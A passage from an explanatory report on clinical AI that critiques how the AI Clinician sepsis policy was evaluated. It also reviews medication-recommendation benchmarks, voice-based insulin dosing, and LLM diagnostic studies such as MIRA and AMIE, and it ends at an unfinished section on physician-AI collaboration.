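5. They gave each sequence a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The program then searched for the action in each state with the highest expected reward.

The search works backwards from the outcomes. Suppose that after one action, 70% of patients in a state moved to a state worth 60, and 30% to a state worth −20. That action is worth 0.99 × (0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20) = 35.6, where the 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. An action that led to the two states equally often would be worth 19.8, so the program would recommend the first. It repeats this over all the states until its recommendations stop changing. The resulting list of one recommended action per state is called a policy.

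Komorowski and colleagues then applied the policy to 79,073 admissions from 128 other US intensive care units. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than physicians had given. Patients had received a vasopressor 17% of the time and would have received one 30% of the time under the policy.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Testing the recommended doses on patients would have been dangerous, so the team estimated the results from past patients' records. The method weights each patient by the probability that the new policy would have chosen the treatment the patient received, divided by the probability that physicians would have chosen it.

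Suppose 100 patients are in the same state. Physicians gave 20 of them a high dose, and 16 survived. They gave the other 80 a low dose, and 56 survived. With rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the high-dose patients average 60 and the low-dose patients 40, so the physicians' policy scores 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 44. A new policy would give the high dose 90% of the time. Each high-dose patient then gets a weight of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each low-dose patient 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. The weighted average is (20 × 4.5 × 60 + 80 × 0.125 × 40) / 100 = 58, so the new policy looks better, but 90% of the weight comes from the 20 high-dose patients.

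Over a whole stay, the method multiplies the ratios for every step:

w = [π_new(a₁|s₁) / π_phys(a₁|s₁)] × [π_new(a₂|s₂) / π_phys(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. If the choice above came up three times in a stay, a patient who got the high dose every time would have a weight of 4.5³, or 91, and one who got the low dose every time would have a weight of 0.002.

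By this method the AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the physicians 56.9. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) gives a rough way to turn such scores into death rates. With stays of about 14 steps, a policy under which nobody died would score about 87. The physicians' score then corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual 16.4%, and the AI Clinician's to a rate between 1% and 2%.

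Better doses of two treatments are very unlikely to prevent nine in ten deaths from sepsis, so a score that implies they would casts doubt on the scoring method. Komorowski and colleagues themselves note that every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to reduce sepsis deaths with a new treatment had failed.

### When 25 patients decide the score

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's creators, tested a similar system on much the same data. Of the 3,855 patients they held out for testing, only 25 on average had nonzero weight in the evaluation.

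Their policy recommended exactly one action in each state, so a single disagreement with the physician reduced a patient's weight to zero. If physicians chose the recommended action half the time, the chance of their doing so at all 13 steps of an average stay would be 1 in 8,192. The remaining patients had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps. Even a policy that always copied the physicians' most common choice would have kept only 167 patients.

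The AI Clinician's creators reduced this problem by assuming that their policy would take the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time, which gives every patient some weight. But if the 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement still divides a patient's weight by about 2,400. The score therefore still depends mostly on patients whose physicians happened to agree with the policy throughout.

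The patients who count toward a policy's score can be much healthier than the rest. When Gottesman and colleagues scored a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors, it appeared to outperform all the others on one version of the method. Only patients who had received neither treatment counted toward its score, and most of them were not very ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same flaw and avoids this kind of scoring for its own sepsis policy.

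Jeter and colleagues pointed out that in most of the AI Clinician's test runs, a policy of giving no drugs also scored above the physicians. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the method tests a no-drug policy only on the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy cannot benefit from the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than physicians gave.

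That answer is only partly convincing. It shows that the AI Clinician is not simply a no-drug policy, but its score could still come mainly from short stays that were going to end well. The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, physicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, physicians rarely chose it, so there was little evidence about its results. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the system was "nowhere near ready" to dose patients directly and needed prospective testing.

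Their paper's second piece of evidence was that patients whose doses came closest to the recommendation had the lowest mortality. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same graph for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody, and got the same U-shaped curve for both, with the fewest deaths where doses matched. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, and most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest doses, so the gap between the real and the recommended dose mainly reflects how ill the patient was.

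Physicians' vasopressor doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations 58% of the time. Physicians gave none 83% of the time and the AI Clinician recommended none 70% of the time, so both must have chosen none at least 53% of the time. At least nine in ten of the agreements therefore involved patients who were not on the drug, and such patients have better odds of survival whatever the AI Clinician recommends.

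Another weakness is that the recommended treatment can depend on the random starting point used to group patients into states. When Gottesman and colleagues reran the clustering program with 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the first run only 26% of the time.

### Severity that physicians saw but nobody recorded

A much larger dataset would fix the shortage of matching patients but not confounding, which arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, if a physician gives more drugs to patients who look worse, and nobody records how they look, the drugs will appear to cause deaths that the illness caused.

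Suppose 1,000 patients have identical structured records, but physicians can see that 400 of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation. A vasopressor lowers the risk of death in both groups, from 50% to 40% for patients with mottled skin and from 10% to 5% for the others. Physicians give it to most of the patients with mottled skin and few of the others.

| | Received vasopressor | Deaths | No vasopressor | Deaths |
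|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin (400) | 300 | 120 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Other patients (600) | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 54 (10%) |
| All (1,000) | 360 | 123 (34%) | 640 | 104 (16%) |

A model trained on the structured record has only the bottom row, in which the drug seems to double the risk of death. It would recommend the drug to nobody and predict about 163 deaths (16%), but the actual number would be 400 × 0.5 + 600 × 0.1 = 260. Under the physicians' treatment choices, 227 patients died, and giving everyone the drug would have reduced that to 190.

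Weighting past patients does not reveal the mistake. Under the new policy, treated patients get a weight of zero and untreated patients all get the same weight, so the estimate is again 16%. With a million patients, the estimate would be more precise but still wrong. Physicians can do better than an algorithm because they have information it lacks, but that information also distorts what the algorithm learns from their decisions. Adding a coded field for mottled skin would fix this by letting the model separate the two rows.

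Gottesman and colleagues found a related problem in their models, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients receive aggressive treatment and many die, so a rarely tried alternative can look better than treatments with known poor results. The AI Clinician's tendency to recommend more vasopressor counts in its favour, because unrecorded severity should have biased it towards recommending less.

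End-of-life care causes a similar distortion. When physicians stop a vasopressor because treatment has become futile, the record shows a dose of zero followed by a death. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who fitted that pattern. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, an August 2026 audit of sepsis policies trained on MIMIC-III, reports that standard evaluation misses harmful habits that a policy learns from palliative care. It describes clinical use of such systems as still "far from reality".

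### What later studies found

Later evidence mostly confirms the objections. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used Korean registry data on 44,894 patients to train policies that chose among six drug combinations for preventing another stroke. The outcome was disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Weighting past patients was unworkable even at this size, because the effective sample was 0.21% of the total. Rhee instead used a method that trains a second model to estimate how patients would fare under the policy.

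In the usual evaluation, the policy outperformed the physicians by 0.0069, on a scale where the full range of disability counts as 1 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for getting worse in the first three days raised the gain to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). A standard check suggested that only an implausibly strong hidden factor could explain that result.

Rhee then scored the policy only on the difference between each patient's actual disability and the prediction of a separate model, which used 743 facts that did not include the treatment. A patient predicted to end at 4 who ended at 3 counts as a success, and one predicted to end at 1 who did so counts as neither success nor failure. When Rhee applied this correction to both the final outcome and the early worsening, the gain fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291), which could easily be chance. For outcomes after one year, the correction turned a gain of 0.0133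 into a loss of 0.0004.

The correction may also remove part of any real benefit, about a quarter by Rhee's estimate, but adding that back would still give a gain of only about 0.003. It cannot adjust for severity that the registry never recorded. The study covers one disease in one country, so it does not directly refute the sepsis results, but it shows how a policy can seem to beat physicians when its apparent advantage mostly reflects how ill the patients were on arrival.

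Sepsis researchers have meanwhile turned to narrower questions. The OVISS study used reinforcement learning to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, to the usual first one. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, the team trained the model on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on nearly 11,000 others. Patients whose care matched its recommendations died less often. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, urges caution because this benefit is larger than randomised trials would suggest. In pooled trials, the risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 times the risk without them, with an uncertainty range of 0.87 to 1.04. The guide also notes some evidence that timing and choice of patient matter, so a rule about timing could still be useful.

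A trial could settle this. Under the VASSPR trial protocol, hospitals switch between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute and adding it at 0.4. The assigned threshold does not depend on how ill a patient looks, so unrecorded severity should not favour either one. VASSPR tests two fixed thresholds rather than the rule that OVISS learned, but it addresses the same question of timing.

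Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a study in which the AI Clinician runs in real time in intensive care while senior doctors evaluate it. With 64 participants, including doctors, the study is useful for learning how clinicians respond to the advice but far too small to detect an effect on survival.

### Models that copy prescriptions

*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual task in medication recommendation as predicting a set of drugs that closely matches what the physician prescribed. This task does not address which treatment works. Most of this research uses MIMIC, and the typical model takes a patient's diagnosis and procedure codes and predicts which classes of drug the patient received during the hospital stay.

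The usual score is the Jaccard similarity, the number of drug classes on both the model's list and the patient's, divided by the number on either. Suppose the woman with black stools received five classes of drug, and a model suggests six, of which three are right. The two lists have eight different classes between them, so the score is 3/8, or 0.375. The F1 score for the same lists is 2 × 3 / (5 + 6) = 0.55. *TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave language models the records of similar patients to consult, and its best model scored about the same, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.37 and an F1 of 0.54.

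A higher score would mean closer agreement with physicians, not better treatment. If the physicians forgot to stop the woman's ibuprofen, a model that also continued it would gain a point. A model would lose a point for choosing a sensible alternative from another class.

Drug classes are also too coarse to prescribe from. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RxEval* that the blood thinners heparin and enoxaparin share a class, though only heparin is safe in severe kidney failure. Combining all the drugs from a hospital stay into one list hides the order of decisions. In MIMIC-IV, the sets of drugs that physicians prescribed at two different times in the same stay had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.054. A model could therefore predict the combined list fairly well without identifying which drugs the patient needs at a given time.

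The inputs inflate the scores. Liu and colleagues gave their models the diagnoses from the same visit whose drugs they were predicting, and the recommender *ARMED* (October 2026) also relies on diagnosis titles from MIMIC-IV. Coders finalise these diagnoses only after discharge, so the list includes conditions that took days of tests to find, and sometimes the drugs themselves. One standard code means "long-term use of anticoagulants", so a model could recommend a blood thinner just by reading it. For a woman who is bleeding, that recommendation would be dangerous as well as uninformative.

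Ramadan and colleagues explain that flags marking a diagnosis as present on admission do not solve this, because coders add the flags after assigning the codes. It is unclear how much the late codes inflate the overlap scores, since Ramadan and colleagues measured the codes' effect on predictions of death and not on prescriptions.

Chen and colleagues designed a more realistic test. Each question describes a MIMIC-IV patient up to one moment in the stay, with test results, earlier prescriptions, radiology reports, and a history taken from the notes. The model gets a list that mixes the physician's actual orders with five wrong options, and it has to pick out the drugs, doses and routes the physician ordered. A physician who reviewed 95 of the wrong options judged 96.8% of them clearly inappropriate. The best of 16 language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose exactly the right set in 46.1% of the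 1,547 questions. Stronger models have come out since, so that figure is probably out of date. The test uses free text as well as structured data, and it still treats whatever the physician prescribed as the correct answer.

### Adjusting insulin by voice

In one randomised trial, a few structured numbers were enough to choose insulin doses. Many people with type 2 diabetes take long-acting insulin daily, and finding the right dose means raising it in small steps until their blood sugar before breakfast reaches a target. Clinicians usually adjust the dose at visits three to six months apart, so many patients stay on too little.

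In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 32 adults to usual care or to a program on a smart speaker. A clinician first chose each patient's starting dose, target range and rules for changing the dose. Every day the patient told the speaker the latest blood sugar reading and insulin use, and the program replied with the next dose.

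| Over eight weeks | Voice program | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | more than 56 days |
| Reached the blood sugar target | 81% | 25% |
| Average number of dose changes | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Took insulin as directed | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. The trial was very small, patients reported most of the data themselves, and blood sugar rose in the usual-care group, which may exaggerate the benefit. The researchers could not always tell whether a gap in a patient's log meant a missed dose or a missed entry. But the difference is large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the voice group had healthier patients.

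The program used AI only for the conversation and followed insulin dosing rules from professional societies, so it did not have to discover the drug's effects. The AI Clinician, by contrast, had to infer the effects of its drugs from patients whom physicians had treated differently for unrecorded reasons.

The feedback was also much faster and clearer than in sepsis, where a single outcome after 90 days reflects as many as 18 decisions and everything else that happened to the patient. A high morning reading means that the dose should probably go up. The reading also reflects many things the program was never told, such as a heavier dinner, so the rule can respond to them without knowing the cause. An error in one small step is also easy to reverse, and the program responded to all 11 low readings by lowering the dose.

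The program's benefit came more from adjusting doses often than from making better decisions. Patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician an average of 1.3 times, but the program could change the dose between visits. A more sophisticated program may add nothing when the one it is compared with also gives advice at every meal. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial in type 1 diabetes of a calculator that learned from each patient's past doses. It did no better than a standard calculator over 12 weeks, though the analysis covered only 33 people, who followed its meal doses less often than the standard ones (79% against 94%).

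Clinicians still made the decisions that needed more than a blood sugar reading. They chose who could use the program and set its limits, and they adjusted the instructions for 4 of the 16 patients during the trial. Within those limits, the program changed doses without anyone reviewing each change first.

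## What changes when AI reads the written record too?

LLMs that read clinical notes now diagnose patients more accurately than physicians who read the same notes. Diagnosis is a broader task than forecasting death or sepsis because it requires choosing among thousands of possible conditions, rather than predicting one outcome that developers chose in advance.

But these comparisons leave out much of a physician's work. In most, a nurse or physician had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what seemed to matter. In a 2026 study, an AI questioned real patients itself. Its diagnoses were about as good as the physicians', but the physicians' treatment plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

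### From exam questions to hard cases

The evidence pointed the other way as recently as 2024, when a *Nature Medicine* study by Hager and colleagues found that LLMs diagnosed real hospital cases less accurately than physicians did. According to *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026), the dataset consists of 2,400 MIMIC-IV cases of four abdominal illnesses, including appendicitis and pancreatitis. The comparison with physicians used 80 cases. The result suggested that good scores on medical exams, the usual test at the time, did not carry over to patients' records.

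Newer models soon made that finding outdated. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which works through a problem in steps before answering. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) first tested it on 143 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The model might have seen some of these cases in training, but its list included the right diagnosis nearly as often for cases published after its training data ended (73.5%) as for earlier ones (79.8%), a difference well within chance.

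The same researchers compared o1-preview with physicians on vignettes (written test cases about patients). In 20 teaching cases, each revealed in four stages, 78 of the model's 80 answers earned a perfect score for written reasoning. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, earned perfect scores on 28 of 80 answers, and residents on 16 of 80. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, the model's median score was 86%, against 34% for physicians who could use the internet and their usual reference works.

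However, the model did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss. On six diagnostic cases it scored 97% and physicians 74%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The physicians' scores also came from earlier studies, and five or six cases is a very small sample. Still, later work agrees with the general picture, including the September 2026 primary care comparison in which four LLMs chose tests and first treatments better than physicians did.

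A vignette presents a finished history that is tidier than a real record. A clinician has already chosen which facts to include, such as the patient's travels or her new medicine, and left out most of what else she said. A good score on vignettes shows skill in interpreting those selected facts.

### Emergency patients in Boston

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues then turned to real patients. They picked 80 at random from those who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the hospital behind MIMIC, over two weeks, and whom the hospital admitted to general medicine or intensive care. They could not retrieve one record, which left 79. They took the data straight from each record at three points:

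- At triage, a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a physician. The nurse had recorded age, sex, vital signs, the main complaint, how the patient arrived, an urgency level, a note and a presumptive diagnosis.
- By the end of the emergency visit, a physician had added a history, examination findings and an account of the reasoning, along with laboratory results and reports on scans.
- On arrival at the ward or intensive care unit, the admitting team had added its own history, examination, assessment and plan.

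OpenAI's o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine worked from the same information and listed up to five possible diagnoses at each point. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing which ones came from o1. When they tried to guess, they answered "can't tell" more than 80% of the time. The table gives the share of lists that contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

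| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After the emergency physician | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the 2024 preprint. The version that *Science* published in April 2026 covers 76 cases, and its title no longer includes the word "superhuman". According to the medical reference service epocrates, o1 was right or nearly right at triage in 51 of those cases (67.1%), and the physicians in 38 (50.0%) and 42 (55.3%). o1's rate had risen to 81.6% by the time of admission, according to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*.

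With 76 patients, each score has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so the size of the lead is uncertain. The scoring also rewards long lists because it doesn't penalize wrong entries. But o1 was ahead of both physicians at all three stages. Newer models are much stronger, so the study probably understates what AI can do with such a file today.

In the preprint, o1's lead over both physicians shrank as more information became available. Its lead over the better physician fell from 11 points at triage to 9 and then to 4 at admission. Its lead over the other stayed at 18 or 19 points until admission, when it fell to 11. The lead probably shrank partly because the later files contain the treating physicians' own conclusions.

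### Who wrote down what the AI read?

o1's lead over physicians was largest, or close to it, at triage, where the record contains the least information. If AI fell short of physicians because it lacked data, it should have done worst against them there. Missing information did not hurt o1's performance any more than it hurt that of physicians who had the same file.

But those physicians were not treating the patients, so they couldn't ask a question, press on an abdomen or notice that somebody looked frightened. The study includes the physicians and nurses who could do these things only through the text they wrote. It therefore compares AI with physicians who were also working from the written record, and doesn't measure how either would do against the physician in the room.

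Suppose the nurse who meets the woman with black stools writes "pale, clammy, fainted Tuesday, ibuprofen all week". An LLM given that note could put a bleeding ulcer near the top of its list. In the notation of the swap test, the nurse has moved part of the private information U into the data X. LLMs did little better than guessing on some coded tables, but a short note from an observant nurse contains much of what those tables lack. If nobody asks about the blood thinner, it stays in U for every reader of the file, human or AI.

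The argument about limited data therefore needs revising. An AI does not need a fuller record than a physician to interpret a case equally well, but it does depend on somebody having asked the right questions and written down the answers, which a longer record does not guarantee.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues caution that emergency physicians mostly decide how urgent a case is, whether to admit the patient and what to do at once, and that a good list of diagnoses is only part of that work. The hospital had admitted every patient in the sample, so the study provides no evidence on whether o1 could tell who was safe to send home.

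### An AI that asks for its own information

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers et al., *Nature*, June 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An agent is an LLM that can take actions through software. MIRA worked on 574 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV in a simulated hospital record system, and it had to choose what information to gather.

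Each case began with a conversation in which a second LLM played the patient and answered MIRA's questions from the history in that patient's record. MIRA could then request examination findings, blood tests, cultures and scans. The software returned the hospital's recorded results, or "N/A" if the hospital had never done the test. Finally, MIRA gave a diagnosis, prescribed drugs, ordered procedures and planned the admission. MIRA had eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026).

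Physicians worked through 311 of the cases, one physician per case, using a screen interface with the same simulated patient and tools. The first group had four residents and two specialists. After the reviewers objected that this group was too junior, the team recruited four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience, who worked through the same 311 cases.

MIRA's diagnosis was right in 87.8% of the cases and the physicians' in 78.1%, according to Nature Asia's *Medical AI models for patient management* (2026). The press release credits the 78.1% to a panel of six, but the counts in the paper's supplement fit the four board-certified physicians. The mixed group of six was right in about 72%. The percentages and counts together give this breakdown:

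| Compared with MIRA | Both right | MIRA alone right | Physician alone right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four board-certified physicians | 225 | 48 | 18 | 20 |
| Four residents and two specialists | 209 | 64 | 14 | 24 |

A split of 48 to 18 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0003). That calculation accounts for chance in which cases came up, but not in which physicians took part. Four physicians handled about 78 cases each, so one weak or hurried participant could move the total by several points. MIRA's lead also varied by diagnosis. For pancreatitis, only MIRA was right in eight cases and only the physician in one. For pancreatic cancer, each was the only one right in three cases. No single diagnosis had enough cases for a firm conclusion.

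### What MIRA's reviewers objected to

*Nature* published several rounds of reviewers' reports and replies. They are unusually useful because the objections apply to most studies of this kind.

One reviewer complained that every case fitted one of eight diagnoses, which leaves out the vague and overlapping illnesses common in emergency medicine. Ferber and colleagues replied that neither MIRA nor the physicians knew the list, so the task was open-ended. They had also left patients' other illnesses in the cases, and one patient took 34 medicines at home. They dropped only 26 of 600 candidate cases, because those records lacked crucial evidence such as an X-ray taken at another hospital.

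The reply answers only part of the objection. Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that they left out patients who arrived with a different complaint and were diagnosed days later. Emergency physicians are most likely to misdiagnose these patients. Each simulated case also had to contain the test that makes the diagnosis possible, such as a chest image for pneumonia, so an agent that requests many tests will usually reach the decisive one.

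*MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) covers a much wider range, with a benchmark of 10,000 MIMIC cases across 19 diseases. But a clinician first chose diseases that the available tools could diagnose, so this larger benchmark also favours illnesses that leave clear evidence in the record.

The simulated patient drew the most criticism. A reviewer called it a "perfect historian" because its answers came from a summary written after the hospital stay and were likely to be clearer and more orderly than a sick person's. Ferber and colleagues replied that the simulated patient had only the summary's section on the present illness, with nothing about the later hospital course. They audited all 933 conversations and found that it never revealed the diagnosis early. It also withheld the diagnosis when given 880 prompts designed to trick it.

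Ferber and colleagues then tested six more difficult versions of the simulated patient, including ones that insisted they were healthy, were convinced they had cancer, or struggled with the language. MIRA's accuracy did not fall over 480 runs. The researchers also point out that any tidiness in the simulated patient's answers helped the physicians too.

These checks show that the simulated patient did not give the answer away, but they cannot detect whether the history left out everything irrelevant. A physician chose what to include in that history after asking about the symptoms that seemed relevant, and often knew how the case ended.

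The equal conditions also removed an advantage that physicians normally have. A good clinician may uncover a crucial fact by asking a real patient the right question, but here neither physicians nor the AI could get a fact that was missing from the written history. Whether a requested test returns a report or "N/A" also reflects earlier judgement. If a request for a lung scan returns a report, the person asking can tell that the original team suspected something in the lungs.

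A third objection was that the task suited a program better than a physician. Ferber and colleagues replied that the physicians had the same tools and could continue as long as they liked, while MIRA was limited to 20 conversational turns. They wanted to isolate the part of the work that happens in the record system, and they agree that medicine involves much more. They concede that in practice, physicians might have consulted pharmacy records, earlier notes, or photographs of medicine packages on a patient's phone.

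The way blood tests were ordered probably hurt the physicians more than any of these. Hospital staff usually order blood tests in panels, with one click for a dozen or more values, but in the simulation the physicians had to pick each value separately from a list of about 250. That is tedious for a person but trivial for a program. MIRA requested 51.1% of the blood values that the hospital had recorded, while the two groups of physicians requested 28.3% and 34.6%. This difference may explain some of MIRA's lead in diagnosis.

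A reviewer saw the same figures as a weakness, arguing that an agent that gains accuracy by ordering more tests is merely expensive. Ferber and colleagues answered that MIRA still requested about half of what the hospital had actually measured, and that the extra tests were cheap blood tests. Scans cost more and carry more risk. The physicians did better than MIRA at requesting the scans on record in 46 cases, and MIRA did better in 22.

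Their replies cite Microsoft's MAI-DxO as evidence that such systems can also save money. The system, described in *Science* in October 2026, has several LLM roles that work through difficult published cases step by step, deciding which test to request next. One role tracks the running cost and can veto low-value tests. According to Ferber and colleagues' summary, MAI-DxO diagnosed more accurately than physicians and spent about 20% less on tests.

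Unlike MIRA, MAI-DxO has an LLM invent a plausible result when the published case doesn't include a requested test. Ferber and colleagues rejected this for their own patients, arguing that for someone who takes 26 medicines, even a small error in an invented value could mislead every later decision. Their method limits the AI to tests that someone had already chosen to do, while Microsoft's depends on how realistic the invented results are.

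The reviewers also caught a misleading measure. In the first draft, MIRA correctly listed 94.6% of patients' home medicines and the physicians 5.1%. Many physicians had written "continue home medications", which is normal in an emergency department, but they got no credit for it. Ferber and colleagues then counted such phrases as correct. The physicians still reached only 12.5% and 18%, against MIRA's 95%, probably because busy emergency staff leave this job to the ward. The final paper presents the result as a measure of complete paperwork, not of better clinical skill.

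No reply could settle two remaining concerns. GPT-4o's training data may have included MIMIC-IV, although access to that dataset requires registration, and Ferber and colleagues say their results may therefore be an upper bound. The hospital had also admitted all 574 patients, so the team built 80 extra cases of pneumonia and lung clots to test whether MIRA could tell who needed admission. It missed nobody who did, but those cases were partly constructed, and both illnesses have well-known scoring rules for the decision.

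An AI can have access to the record and still misread it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes an agent run by Claude Opus 4.6 that reviewed hormone treatment for a 69-year-old woman. Steroid eye medicine and opioids had suppressed the signal that tells her adrenal glands to make cortisol. The agent gave too much weight to one high laboratory value and concluded that the glands themselves had failed. It recommended a drug that she did not need and that can raise blood pressure and overload the body with fluid. The agent had retrieved the right entries, so more data would not have prevented the mistake. This one failure was chosen as an illustration and can't establish an error rate, and other models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.6.

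### Managing an illness over several visits

Alongside MIRA, *Nature* published work on a second system, Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), which holds text conversations with patients. In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AMIE could also manage an illness, which includes choosing tests and drugs, checking whether the treatment works, and sometimes deciding to wait.

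One part of AMIE talks to the patient and keeps a running summary. The other plans the treatment. It searches a library of 627 clinical guideline documents, reads about six in full, drafts four plans and merges them into one. It cites a guideline for each recommendation, so a physician can check where the advice came from.

Trained actors played patients in 100 scenarios across five specialties. Each actor had three text conversations with AMIE and three with one of 21 primary care physicians, at least a day apart, without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians then judged the plans. AMIE's plans were "non-inferior", meaning they were not worse than the physicians' by more than a preset margin. They were also more precise about treatments and tests and followed guidelines more closely.

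The study design suited AMIE in two ways. AMIE communicates only by typing, while primary care physicians normally see or hear their patients. The researchers also built the scenarios around British guidelines, which favors a system that consults guidelines at every step. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues note that two physicians given the same patient may reasonably choose differently because their circumstances differ. A scripted patient brings few of those circumstances, such as a job that rules out weekly blood tests.

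### When the AI questions real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston primary care clinic between April and November 2025. One hundred adults described their problem to AMIE in a text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, but never had to. The clinic's staff then saw the patients as usual.

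AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and its first three included it in 75%. Three clinicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's staff, without knowing the source. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses (p = 0.6) or in how appropriate (p = 0.1) and safe (p = 1.0) the plans were, but they rated the staff's plans more practical (p = 0.003) and more cost-effective (p = 0.004).

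The tie on diagnosis is impressive because AMIE had only what the patient typed, while the clinic's staff could order tests and examine people who came in person. But it is weaker than it looks. The staff received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before each visit, so neither their own diagnoses nor the final one in the chart was independent of AMIE's. Finding no difference in a study of 100 patients also doesn't show that there is none.

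The comparison of treatment plans is cleaner because the researchers never showed AMIE's plans to the staff. A practical plan depends on things that rarely come up in a chat about symptoms, such as what the clinic can offer this week and whether the patient will come back for a scan. The staff knew their clinic, and many could also draw on what they learned during the visit. If that explains their advantage, private information improved care, and that information was more about what was feasible than about what was wrong with the patient. An AI could learn some of it if the clinic wrote it down, just as it can learn from a nurse's note.

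The study is also the best evidence so far on whether an AI can gather information as well as interpret it. AMIE chose its own questions and checked its summary with the patient before offering an assessment. But people had already narrowed the range of cases it saw. Triage staff had decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Each patient had a single main complaint, spoke English as a first language and could use a computer. The study excluded mental health problems and known pregnancy.

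The woman with black stools would probably have told AMIE about her blood thinner if it had asked about her medicines. She may not have known that she looked grey, so she might not have typed it. The clinic would have sent her to an emergency department before AMIE asked her anything, so the evidence for patients like her still comes from files that somebody else wrote.

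## Do physicians working with AI do better than either alone?

Physicians who get AI advice usually do better than physicians who don't. They beat the AI mainly on tasks where physicians were already stronger. Where the AI is stronger, physicians tend to reject some of its right answers, so their accuracy falls between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. Most of this evidence comes from written cases. A large randomised trial in Kenyan clinics found that AI advice improved notes and treatment plans but had no clear benefit for patients.

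### Correcting wrong answers and spoiling right ones

Suppose a physician is right about a case with probability p. After seeing AI advice, the physician corrects a share c of the wrong answers and abandons a share m of the right ones. The accuracy with advice is then

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)c

Suppose a physician working alone gets 500 of 1,000 cases right (p = 0.5). If AI advice corrects 40% of the wrong answers (c = 0.4) and spoils 10% of the right ones (m = 0.1), the physician gains 200 cases and loses 50. That leaves 650 right, a gain of 15 percentage points. But if the AI alone is right 75% of the time, it would get 750 right without physician review, 100 more than the physician gets with its advice.

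AI advice improves a physician's accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. If a physician working alone is right with probability p, and advice corrects a fraction c of wrong answers and spoils a fraction m of right ones, then (1 − p)c must be larger than pm, which means p must be below c/(c + m). With c = 0.4 and m = 0.1, that threshold is 0.8. A physician who is right 90% of the time would drop to 85%, because there are few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil.

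The outcome also depends on how well the physician can tell good advice from bad. If the AI is just as accurate on the cases the physician gets wrong as on the others, a physician who always adopts its answer has c = 0.75 and m = 0.25, and reaches 75%, the same as the AI. Under the same assumption, a physician who could always tell which of the two answers was right would have c = 0.75 and m = 0, and would reach 87.5%. Physicians working with AI can therefore, in principle, do better than either alone.

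### What happens on average

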